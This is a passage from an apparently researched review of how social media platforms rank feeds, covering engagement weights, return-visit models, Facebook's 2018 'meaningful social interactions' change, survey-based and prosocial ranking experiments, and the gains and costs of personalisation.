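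Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, ask which behaviours deserve more weight in a weighted sum. They consider how well a behaviour indicates value, how easily content creators can manipulate it, and how accurately a platform can predict it. Quoting a post may be strong evidence that someone values it, but if the platform predicts quotes badly, a large weight on them will mostly add noise. They tested their approach on about 70 million web links shared on Facebook. Weights that allowed for noise gave users more value than weights that ignored it, and also reduced misinformation, which the method had not directly targeted.

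### Inferring value from whether people return

Another way to separate value from impulse is to look at when people come back. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) build on Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the impulsive and deliberate selves, which they call System 1 and System 2. They assume that a gripping but useless visit makes someone likely to return soon, but that this effect fades faster than the effect of a useful visit.

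They express this with a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another:

return rate = μ + Σ (α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s))

The sum covers all of a person's earlier visits, and s is the time since each one. The other terms are:

- μ is the rate at which the person would visit anyway.
- α₁ is the average number of further visits that a visit triggers through impulse, and α₂ is the number it triggers through usefulness.
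- β₁ and β₂ are the speeds at which these effects fade, with β₁ greater than β₂.

Suppose time is measured in days, β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1. A gripping visit has α₁ = 0.4 and α₂ = 0.1, and a useful visit has α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.4. The table shows how much each visit adds to the return rate, in visits per day.

| Time since the visit | Gripping visit | Useful visit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 | 0.80 |
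| 12 hours | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 1 day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 2 days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Each of the two visits directly triggers half a further visit on average, so a platform that only counted returns would rate them equally. A platform can distinguish them by when the returns happen.

To connect visits to posts, the model describes each post by a list of numbers representing its features. Each person has two lists of the same kind, one for what grips them and one for what is useful to them. The closer the posts in a visit match a list, the higher the corresponding α. Once the platform has estimated both lists, it ranks posts only by how closely they match the usefulness list.

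Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the timing of visits reveals both lists. This requires the two effects to fade at different speeds and the person to have seen a wide enough variety of posts. It also requires that what a person sees doesn't depend on when they visited before. Real feeds break this condition whenever they show someone what they missed while away.

The tests used simulated users who behaved exactly as the model assumes. The software could separate impulse from usefulness when they faded at speeds of 4 and 1, but not when they faded equally fast. The successful test used 1,024 samples of 1,000 visits each for a single user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce that much data. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from similar people, which would help but make the estimates less personal.

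In the simulations, ranking by estimated usefulness gave users the most value possible. Ranking by a mixture of both lists gave about half that value once the lists conflicted slightly. The drop was this sharp partly because the simulated posts came in ten distinct types, so a small conflict was enough to switch the recommendations from the most useful type entirely to the most gripping one. A real platform has many posts that are somewhat gripping and somewhat useful, so the loss would probably be more gradual.

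People also return for reasons other than value, which is a bigger problem. The model leaves out long-term addiction, so Ruth's steady nightly visits could count as evidence that the car-park arguments are useful to her. A company could produce the same pattern by rewarding daily visits. Some of the most useful visits also end the need to return, as when a person finds a job or a partner, and the model would give them too little credit.

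The platform's goal matters too. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a company using the model to maximise daily users might do so by making each visit more gripping. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022), an earlier paper that models return rates, adds the assumption that interest declines with long use, so even good recommendations can't increase usage for ever.

### Weights or limits?

In any weighted sum, a good score on one quality can make up for a bad score on another. Suppose a person gives caring and tolerance a weight of 1 each, and power a weight of −1. A post that scores 6 on all three expresses power as strongly as possible, but its total is 6 + 6 − 6 = 6, so it ranks above post A, which gets 4. A hard constraint, such as "show nothing that scores above 4 on power", would remove the post whatever its other scores.

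Constraints can also apply to a whole feed. Suppose a platform has two places to fill, and ranks posts by predicted engagement plus 0.1 for each point of caring. On both Monday and Tuesday, two posts with no caring score 0.9 and 0.8. On Monday, a post with 4 points of caring has a predicted engagement of 0.5, so it scores 0.9 and gets a place. On Tuesday, the best post with 4 points has a predicted engagement of only 0.2, so it scores 0.6 and doesn't appear. A rule that one of the two posts must have at least 4 points of caring would show it on both days, but would lower predicted engagement by 0.3 on Monday and 0.6 on Tuesday. The constraint guarantees a minimum amount of caring however much engagement is lost, whereas the weight limits how much engagement the platform will give up for each point of caring and so can leave the feed with none.

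With a constraint, a small rating error can determine whether a post near the cut-off is shown. If ratings are off by about a point on average, a limit of 4 will remove some harmless posts and let through some it should have stopped. A platform also needs a rule for days when no post qualifies.

An even stricter approach is to rank the values themselves, so that a lower value counts only when posts tie on every higher one. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues considered this and rejected it, following Schwartz's view that trade-offs among all of a person's values predict behaviour better than the top few alone. The approach would also give labelling errors too much influence. If caring ranked first, one extra point for it would outweigh any difference in the other values.

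They suggest that platforms might put limits on users as well, for example by keeping each person's exposure to a value within a set range of what the whole population sees, so that nobody could mute opposing values completely. This might prevent some echo chambers, but it would overrule people who had thought carefully about what they wanted to avoid.

In the research on constraints that Agarwal and colleagues review, the platform or a policy sets the limits, which may cover fairness, diversity or legal requirements. Users could also set limits, such as "no more than three posts about the election in any twenty". This is easier to understand than a weight of −0.4 on politics, and anyone can check whether the feed meets it.

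## What happened when the objective was changed?

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would rank its News Feed to encourage "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Mark Zuckerberg told product teams to focus on helping people interact with each other rather than find relevant content, according to Fortune (2018). He cited research suggesting that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for well-being than contact with other people, and said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall.

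The company also had a business reason for the change. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported from internal documents that comments, likes and reshares declined throughout 2017, and that staff feared people would eventually leave.

Facebook measured meaningful interaction with points. A like earned a post 1 point, a reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers adjusted these points according to whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before multipliers, a holiday photo with 40 likes and one significant comment would earn 70 points, while a post that started an argument, with 5 likes and ten significant comments, would earn 305.

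In tests that August, time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. The decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved. People found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many said the quality of their feeds had gone down.

Company researchers also found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage to get comments and reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". He pointed to a post mocking white people that drew 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's posts about animals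 and self-care struggled. BuzzFeed had lost traffic and had an interest in complaining, but Facebook's data scientists reached similar conclusions.

Facebook's experiments found much smaller effects. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects results from leaked company documents. In one test, the change raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. In another, a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those with the new ranking and those who had kept the old one for six months.

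These experiments couldn't detect the harm that the researchers worried about most, which was that the new ranking would change what people write. If a Polish political party writes angrier posts to suit the new ranking, people who still have the old ranking can see them too, so comparing the two groups misses the change.

Facebook's data scientists proposed fixes, including removing a boost for posts that seemed likely to collect comments and shares as they passed along chains of reshares. Facebook removed it for posts about civic matters and health in spring 2020. When a manager proposed going further, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea, but she wrote in a memo that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact" (MSI stands for "meaningful social interactions"). In 2021 the company stopped promoting political posts based on how many comments and shares it predicted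 they would get.

In response to the reporting, a Facebook spokesman pointed out that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. That is a fair reply to anyone who blames the 2018 change for polarisation in general, but it doesn't address the evidence about what the new ranking rewarded.

Zuckerberg said his aim was well-being, but Facebook judged its teams on a count of interactions, and when the two conflicted he protected the count. In 2018 Facebook gave points to kinds of interaction it had picked, rather than to interactions that people said they found meaningful, so the results aren't direct evidence against human-centred objectives. However, any platform that adopted such an objective would also need a number for its teams to raise, and could end up protecting that number when it conflicted with the objective.

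Facebook's interest in reducing passive viewing didn't last. In *Finding and Sharing Reels on Facebook Just Got Easier and More Fun* (2025), its parent company, Meta, reported as good news that Americans were spending over 20% more time watching videos on Facebook than a year earlier.

### Changes that paid off later

Cunningham and colleagues based their review on a one-day workshop with 18 participants, who included staff from seven major platforms. They looked at signals other than engagement, including "quality" scores for each item, such as how likely it is to be clickbait. The table shows three changes whose early and later effects differed.

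| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube added watch time to clicks as an objective in 2012 | Clicks fell | More people kept using the site |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time was higher than in a comparison group after three months |
| Facebook removed some quality scores from the ranking for a random group of users | They saw about 0.4% more posts after a month | They were less active than other users after two years |

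The usual A/B test of a week or two would probably have favoured the wrong option in all three cases.

The results also suggest that a company can improve a feed without giving up its commercial goals. Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement* (2023) argues that executives care most about whether people keep using the product, and would sacrifice a lot of engagement to retain them. If so, they have a reason to demote clickbait even if that reduces viewing in the short term.

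But a quality score reflects the company's idea of quality. People may stay longer on a site with less clickbait even if they disagree with the company about what else is low quality. These results are therefore stronger evidence for looking beyond short-term engagement than for ranking by what users endorse.

Outsiders can check only part of the evidence. The YouTube figures come from Cristos Goodrow, a company executive, and the Facebook figures come from leaked documents and a journalist's book. The review's broader claim that many kinds of quality score improve retention is based mainly on what participants said at the workshop. Companies may also be more willing to talk about the demotions that benefited them.

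### From watch time to satisfaction surveys

YouTube later added surveys to its ranking, asking people what they thought of particular videos. One version offered answers from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Workshop participants explained that it is hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on ordinary five-point scales, so a survey needs several ways to say that something was good. YouTube then trained a model on the answers to predict how everyone else would respond.

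Such predictions can be weak. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions accounted for about 4% of the variation. A platform can tell little from them about whether one person will be glad to have seen one video, but it can still improve a feed by applying them to billions of choices. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey when ranking political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

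Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their survey models was linked to long-term retention. The reviewers knew of no clear public evidence for this in 2024. Meta has since published two experiments.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks some viewers how well a short video matches their interests. When Meta's earlier rules classed a video as a match, viewers agreed only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the survey raised this to 63.2%. Meta added the model's predictions to the ranking and tested the change on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

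The higher ratings are less impressive than they look, because Meta had trained the model to predict answers to the same question. The rise in engagement could mean that people enjoyed the videos more, or that Meta had found a better way to keep them watching.

In its second experiment, *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. Adding their answers to a model that predicted whether they would come back the next day raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. Adding answers about whether the video was worth their time or matched their interests did not significantly improve the model.

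The researchers then spent 14 days using predicted answers to promote some videos and demote others. Visits per user rose by 0.03%, or about one extra visit a year for someone who opens the app ten times a day. Reported content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that a two-week test doesn't show that people benefit in the long run.

Neither survey question measures what people endorse. At one in the morning, Ruth could truthfully answer that the car-park arguments match her interests and that she is very likely to come back for more, so a platform could replace watch time with these surveys and still give her the same feed.

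### Turning partisan hostility up and down

Researchers outside the companies have tested objectives that concern society as well as the individual user. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) used a language model to rate posts for attitudes that threaten democracy, then ranked a feed by those ratings. The model's ratings matched those of trained human raters about as well as the raters' matched each other's. The new ranking reduced polarisation in an experiment with a fixed set of posts.

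*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) later tested this on people's own feeds. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 election campaign. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between parties, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. These posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

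Participants installed a browser extension that left their feeds unchanged for three days and then re-ranked them for seven. In one experiment, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for a random half of the participants. In the other, it added more flagged posts. All participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

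| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure to flagged posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards, in degrees | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger while using the feed, on a 100-point scale | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while using the feed, on a 100-point scale | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The opposite results in the two experiments are good evidence that the posts themselves caused the change. The size of the effect is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the group that saw fewer hostile posts. The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey, and the researchers didn't follow participants long enough to tell whether the warmth lasted.

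The 2024 version of the paper reported no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes. According to ScienceBlog, a later version published in *Science* in 2025 found that people who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts in total, though they engaged with a slightly higher share of the posts they saw. A company that adopted this ranking should therefore expect people to use its platform somewhat less.

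### Hiding toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, found a clearer commercial cost. For six weeks, their browser extension hid toxic posts and comments from randomly selected users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. One of the researchers, writing in ProMarket (*How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media*, 2025), reports 742 participants and describes toxic content as rude, disrespectful or hostile. Users whose feeds were filtered spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements.

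This could mean that people wanted the toxic posts back. The researchers examined that possibility in a separate survey experiment and found evidence that toxicity makes people curious and that engagement doesn't necessarily reflect their welfare. For example, someone may open a hostile thread out of curiosity and later regret it.

People whose feeds contained less toxicity also wrote less toxic posts. What one person sees can therefore affect what their friends read, even if the friends' rankings stay the same. Asking each user about their own feed would miss this effect.

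### Five new rankings for six months

The largest independent test so far ran from September 2024 to February 2025. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) invited researchers to submit ranking methods, had expert judges assess them, and tested three of the entries along with two methods of their own. The study covered 9,386 people who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer. A control group kept the platforms' usual rankings.

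| Ranking | What it did | Effect on partisan polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowered insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | Not significant |
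| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that both Republicans and Democrats would probably value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added posts on topics that interested the person, from 95 credible news sources of varied politics | −0.044 SD |

Across all five rankings, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but the earlier figure covers only warmth towards the other party. In the newer study, the gap shrank partly because people felt cooler towards their own party.

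The fall in polarisation was statistically significant, but only at the 5% level, and the researchers had planned to examine ten outcomes. If the rankings had no effect and the outcomes were independent, at least one of the ten would pass that test about 40% of the time. But all five estimates pointed in the same direction and the result fits the earlier experiment on X, so a small real effect is more likely than none.

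The rankings had no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy between groups or support for political violence. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team says in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that it doesn't know why. Still, the increase on X is evidence against the common assumption that changing a platform's own ranking always reduces use.

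People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. The drop was largest for Add News, at 0.068, and Challenging Stereotypes, at 0.064. The team suggests that the methods needed more testing with users, or that more news about the other side is depressing. The combined ranking that promoted bridging posts and demoted toxic ones didn't significantly worsen people's experiences.

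The researchers expect larger effects if a platform adopts such a ranking, because the extension couldn't change feeds on phones and gave users no reason to write their posts differently. Facebook's experience in 2018 supports the idea that users adapt their posts to the ranking, though it also shows that they may do so in ways nobody intended. A party that learned to sound compassionate while smearing its opponents might do well under a ranking that favours compassionate language. Some of the researchers are now building software to offer similar feeds on Bluesky, where such responses might begin to appear.

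### When users endorse something that harms others

Add News had the largest estimated effect on polarisation and the largest drop in reported experience. A platform might keep it if polarisation were its only concern, but would probably drop it if it followed users' reports. Users might still endorse such a feed on reflection even if they didn't enjoy it, but the experiment didn't measure this.

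The conflict is harder to resolve when people do endorse the harmful option. After careful thought, someone might want a feed full of attacks on the other party because they believe it deserves them. In the simulation of Twitter feeds ranked by stated preference, posts from political opponents largely disappeared, while attacks on them remained about as common. The people harmed by such a feed include those under attack, who have no say in how someone else ranks posts.

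In 2020 Facebook asked people whether particular posts were "good for the world". An internal analysis found that users were more likely than average to judge posts with very high reach as bad for the world. People can evidently enjoy or share something that other users consider harmful. But Cunningham and colleagues cite former Facebook employees who said that the company chose this wording because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. They note that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial demotion.

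### Ranking by approval across divides

A bridging system gives other people's views some weight by promoting posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. For example, a platform with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans could estimate what share of each group would approve of a post, then promote posts that appeal to both.

| | Democrats who approve | Republicans who approve | Average | Lower of the two |
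|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Post B | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% |

Ranking by average approval puts A first. A simple bridging rule that ranks by the lower of the two parties' approval figures puts B first, because A's popularity with one party can't make up for the other's dislike.

X uses a related method for Community Notes, the corrections that users write for misleading posts. It favours notes supported by people on both sides of the disagreement about a post. Twitter's researchers found in 2022 that these notes were more helpful and better at correcting false information. A 2020 Facebook study similarly found that comments with politically mixed engagement tended to be of much higher quality.

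Some systems look for bridging language instead of approval from different sides. The two Uprank Bridging methods in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge did this, and so did *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024), whose title gives its main finding. Language is easier to score because a platform doesn't need to know anyone's politics, but a curious and compassionate post can still please only one side.

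Approval from both sides of a divide does not guarantee that a post is true or fair. A post mocking a small religious minority might rank high with 60% approval from both parties, while an accurate report of that minority's mistreatment might please only one party and rank low. The result depends on which divide the platform measures, so choosing it is a political decision even though the formula contains no list of approved opinions.

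### Who should choose society's values?

Any platform that ranks for social benefit is open to the objection that nobody elected it to decide what is good for society. Many people would object to a company secretly changing how they feel about a political party, even by one or two degrees and with good intentions.

Jia and colleagues reply that feeds already embed values, because even a ranking that ignores democratic attitudes affects how often people see them expressed. This justifies examining the existing values, but it doesn't give a company or a group of researchers the authority to pick new ones.

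Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict constructive, not to eliminate it or enforce consensus. This answers the worry that a kinder feed would suppress disagreement. But people may have good reasons to be angry with a party, and a ranking system that demotes moral outrage can't easily separate justified outrage from unjustified outrage. The researchers also acknowledge that scholars dispute whether dislike between parties leads to support for violence or undemocratic behaviour. In their experiment, dislike fell slightly and support for violence didn't measurably change.

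A platform could apply social values only to posts that affect other people. Users' own values would then determine whether they see more jazz or more football, while a published rule would limit how far the feed promotes threats or abuse. Someone would still have to write the rule, but it would cover far fewer posts than a general instruction to improve society. People who objected to the rule could also read exactly what it said.

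Public service broadcasters take their values from a public mandate. The BBC's Royal Charter requires it to inform, educate and entertain, and to serve purposes such as providing impartial news and supporting learning. Parliament debates the charter when it comes up for renewal, and an outside regulator, Ofcom, assesses the BBC's performance. If the BBC's streaming service ranks a documentary about local councils above a more popular quiz show, its staff can cite the charter to justify the choice.

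The mandate doesn't specify how many places the documentary should rise. It also gives politicians some influence over the broadcaster, which viewers may trust less than they trust a company. It works partly because the BBC answers mainly to one country. Facebook would need to reconcile the wishes of many countries, including some whose governments would define "constructive" debate as debate that doesn't criticise them.

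## What do people gain and lose when personalisation is limited?

Most of the experiments so far changed a feed's objective but kept the feed personalised. Some critics would go further and stop platforms from using personal data to order feeds. They want to protect people's privacy and control over their own attention, and to shield them from pressure aimed at their weaknesses. Platforms reply that people would get less relevant feeds, spend longer searching and discover less, and that small creators would lose their audiences.

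### What personalisation gives people

Suppose a video site has 1,000 visitors and recommends one video to each. Every visitor has a 5% chance of watching a comedy sketch. Ten visitors keep bees and have a 50% chance of watching a video about beekeeping, which the other 990 would almost never watch. Without personal data, the site recommends the sketch to everyone and gets 50 views on average. With personal data, it recommends the beekeeping video to the beekeepers and gets 54.5. Total viewing rises by only 9%, but the beekeepers watch ten times as much, and the maker of the beekeeping video gains an audience.

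Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) estimated the overall gain from personalisation on Netflix in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*. They fitted a statistical model to the viewing of two million US users, who could choose from about 7,000 titles, and used the model to predict what would happen if Netflix recommended titles differently.

| Replacement for the current system | Predicted change in engagement |
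|---|---|
| The type of personalised algorithm Netflix used ten years earlier | −4% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% |
| Random titles | −16% |

The researchers checked the model against a randomised experiment, but the figures in the table are still predictions. Personalisation helped titles that appeal to a fairly large but specific group more than it helped hits or very obscure titles. Netflix employed or paid all six researchers. They decline to make precise claims about how much users benefit. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes the plays and thumbs ratings that Netflix optimises as proxies for whether members stay. More viewing is probably better evidence of benefit on Netflix than on a social feed, because members can cancel their subscriptions.

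*The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, by Tianshu Sun and colleagues, compares home-page recommendations with and without personal data in an experiment on 555,800 customers of the Chinese shopping platform Alibaba. According to USC Marshall's article of the same name (2023), removing the data cut the click-through rate by 75% and the value of purchases by 81%. Small sellers with unusual products lost the most, while large, well-known sellers lost little. Among customers, purchases fell most for women, newcomers to the site and people in smaller cities and towns.

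The 81% figure probably exaggerates the long-run loss. The study removed personal data from a system built to use it, and a shop without that data could redesign its home page around search, categories and questions about what the customer wants. People might also have regretted some of the purchases that the change prevented.

Personalisation can change what people choose without making them consume more. In a news site test reported in *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025), readers with personalised recommendations clicked on more articles but did not necessarily read more overall. Personalisation also needs enough data to work well. Moehring and colleagues cite research in which a news recommender that lacked personal data performed worse than human editors.

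The evidence on discovery is mixed. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) found that personalised recommendations on Spotify raised engagement but narrowed the range of what each person listened to, and made listeners less like one another. But Zielnicki and colleagues predict that replacing Netflix's system with a popularity ranking would make viewing less diverse. Both could be right. If ten people all follow the same five topics, and personalisation moves each of them to two topics that suit them, each person's range shrinks but the group may cover more topics.

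### Random posts for two million people

The largest experiment on removing personalisation took place in India. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, worked with a platform similar to TikTok, which the paper calls TipTop. The platform showed random posts to 2 million users and kept its usual ranking, which maximises time spent, for 6 million others. Kalra focused on "toxic" posts, meaning political posts that attack or threaten India's Muslim minority.

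Over a month, users shown random posts saw 27% fewer toxic posts and spent 35% less time on the platform. They viewed only 14% fewer posts overall, so they apparently spent less time on each one.

The average combines opposite effects. Among people who had previously seen the most toxic content, those who kept the usual ranking saw 38 toxic posts in the month, and those shown random posts saw 49% fewer. Among people who had previously seen the least, those with the usual ranking saw 10 toxic posts and those with the random feed saw 13. Personalisation had been showing more toxic posts to people who engaged with them and fewer to people who didn't.

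The change had little effect on tastes. People shown random posts became 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one, and a later survey found no difference in political attitudes. The most affected users reported spending more time on other apps, so some of the toxic viewing may have moved there. Kalra's simulations suggest that a mixture of varied and personalised posts would reduce the spread of toxic content with less risk of losing users.

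The random feed also did little for privacy. The platform still recorded what people viewed and shared, and users had consented to the experiment only by accepting its terms of service. Taking personal data out of a ranking protects privacy only if the company also collects less of it or stops using it for other purposes.

### The 2020 election experiment

Several large platforms offer a chronological feed of followed accounts, though none is likely to offer a random feed. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to test chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram. For three months around the 2020 US election, they showed some users the newest posts first and left others with the usual ranking. The study covered about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, all of whom had consented (Princeton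 SPIA, 2023).

People with chronological feeds spent substantially less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, content from untrustworthy sources rose by 68.8%, though from a low base of about 3% of what people normally saw. Facebook's usual ranking probably demoted some of those sources, which a chronological feed can't do. People with chronological feeds on Facebook also saw less uncivil content, and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

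Despite these changes, the researchers found no significant effect on political attitudes. They had enough participants to detect a change in polarisation of about 0.03 standard deviations, so a large effect on individual users over those months is unlikely.

Later work suggests that the experiment can't rule out political effects from ranking. Milli and colleagues point out that the experiment, like Facebook's own tests of its 2018 change, couldn't capture how ranking affects what people post. Kalra adds that a chronological feed depends on whom each person follows. If years of ranking had influenced those choices, much of that influence would remain after three months without ranking.

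### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested this possibility by switching some users' feeds in both directions. In the summer of 2023 they recruited American users of X. About 76% said they already used the algorithmic "For You" feed, and the rest used the chronological "Following" feed. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey had 4,965 participants.

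The table compares people who switched with people who started on the same feed and stayed there. The effects are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Following conservative accounts | +0.17 | +0.01 (not significant) |
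| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

People who switched to the algorithm moved in a conservative direction on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine, but those who switched away from it didn't measurably move back. A small sample can't explain the lack of movement after switching off, because that comparison had 3,759 people, while the one for switching on had 1,206.

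Changes in the accounts people followed may explain this. The algorithmic feed contained more posts from conservatives and political activists than the chronological feed, and 58% fewer from news organisations. People who switched to it started following more conservative activists, while people who switched away kept the accounts they already followed. In the chronological feeds that the new followers would have seen, posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common than in the feeds of people who had never switched, though this estimate is imprecise. A feed limited to followed accounts can therefore preserve the effects of a ranking that its user has turned off.

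The explanation isn't certain. People who had already chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more likely to use X for news than those using the algorithmic feed. Gauthier and colleagues still found a difference between switching the algorithmic feed on and switching it off after adjusting for such traits, but the two groups may have differed in unmeasured ways. The political effects also appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, and X has since changed its ranking.

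Neither switch significantly affected well-being within seven weeks, so the experiment provides no evidence that leaving a personalised feed makes people happier over that period.

### Why newest-first often disappoints

Chronological feeds reward frequent posting. Suppose someone follows 100 friends who each post once a week and five brands that each post ten times a day. The friends produce about 14 posts a day and the brands 50, so brands fill 78% of the feed. If the person stops after 20 posts, only four or five will be from friends.

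Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, made the same complaint in September 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* that he said brands and publishers overwhelm chronological feeds, engagement can fall by as much as 50%, and satisfaction drops sharply. Constantin replies that many critics want lower engagement, and that brands post so often because ranked feeds rewarded them for it. Both points are fair, but neither answers the claim about satisfaction. Instagram has an interest in that claim, but it would be a serious objection if independent researchers confirmed it.

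People also choose whom to follow assuming that software will hide most of the posts. A commentator in Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* recalls a Facebook bug that showed people every post from every page they followed. Someone who follows 300 pages would probably need to unfollow most of them to make a chronological feed readable.

Chronological feeds don't suit services without followed accounts. Moehring and colleagues give Netflix and Spotify as examples of platforms where they aren't workable. A list of the newest films would bury nearly all of Netflix's catalogue, including most of what any one person would enjoy. Such a service could avoid personal data by showing popular titles or an editor's selection instead.

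Even so, many people say they like chronological feeds. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans preferred them and 26% preferred algorithmic ones, though the heaviest users preferred algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%. But eNCA's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026) reports that in a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 people in six countries, just a fifth would turn personalisation off if given the option. The surveys asked different people different questions, so they don't necessarily conflict. Some people who ask for a chronological feed may mainly want to see their friends' posts, and a ranking that put friends first could serve them better.

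### Data, objective and control

Arguments about personalisation often mix three separate questions: whether a ranking uses personal data, what its objective is, and who can change it. A platform can change its answer to one without changing the others.

| Feed | Uses personal data? | Objective | Who controls it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical social feed | Yes | Predicted engagement | The platform |
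| A chart of the most-watched videos | No | Engagement | The platform |
| A feed ranked by predicted answers to "Was this worth your time?" | Yes | Survey answers | The platform |
| An engagement-ranked feed that the user chose and can adjust | Yes | Predicted engagement | The user |

The most-watched chart needs no data about Ruth, but if videos of car-park arguments are popular, it shows them to her along with everyone else. The survey-based feed may use as much data about her as the typical one and still show her fewer videos she regrets watching. With the adjustable feed, Ruth could choose engagement ranking for her lunch break, exclude her late-night viewing from the data, and have the feed switch off at eleven. She would have much more control, although the feed would still use her data to predict what she'll watch.

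Using less personal data doesn't always give people more control. In most US states, Instagram now lets parents who supervise a teenager's account make the "Following" feed the default, according to Ammon News' *US teens, and only teens, can have a 'Following' feed*. Teenagers can still open the recommended feeds, but the parent decides which feed appears first. Instagram doesn't offer adults the same setting, though many have asked for it.

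Moehring and colleagues call the choice between engagement-ranked feeds and chronological or non-personalised ones a "false choice". The table supports this view, since someone may object to a platform exploiting their tiredness but be happy for it to remember that they keep bees. Much of the conflict between personalisation and autonomy arises because companies bundle data use, engagement ranking and company control together.

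### Where the trade-off remains

Better design can't remove every conflict between personalisation and privacy. A video site that wants to recommend beekeeping videos to beekeepers has to learn who keeps bees. It could ask people instead of tracking what they watch, which would give them more say, but their answers would still be personal data. A typed request for posts about coping with depression might reveal more than months of viewing history. The site could store such requests only on the person's phone, but ranking models learn by comparing people, so keeping all personal data on phones would probably make the recommendations worse.

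Controlling a feed also takes effort. A feed spares people some of the work of searching, and someone who sets a rule for every topic, author and time of day takes on some of that work again. Newcomers were among the customers who lost most in the Alibaba experiment, and they may also be the least able to say what they want from a catalogue they don't know.

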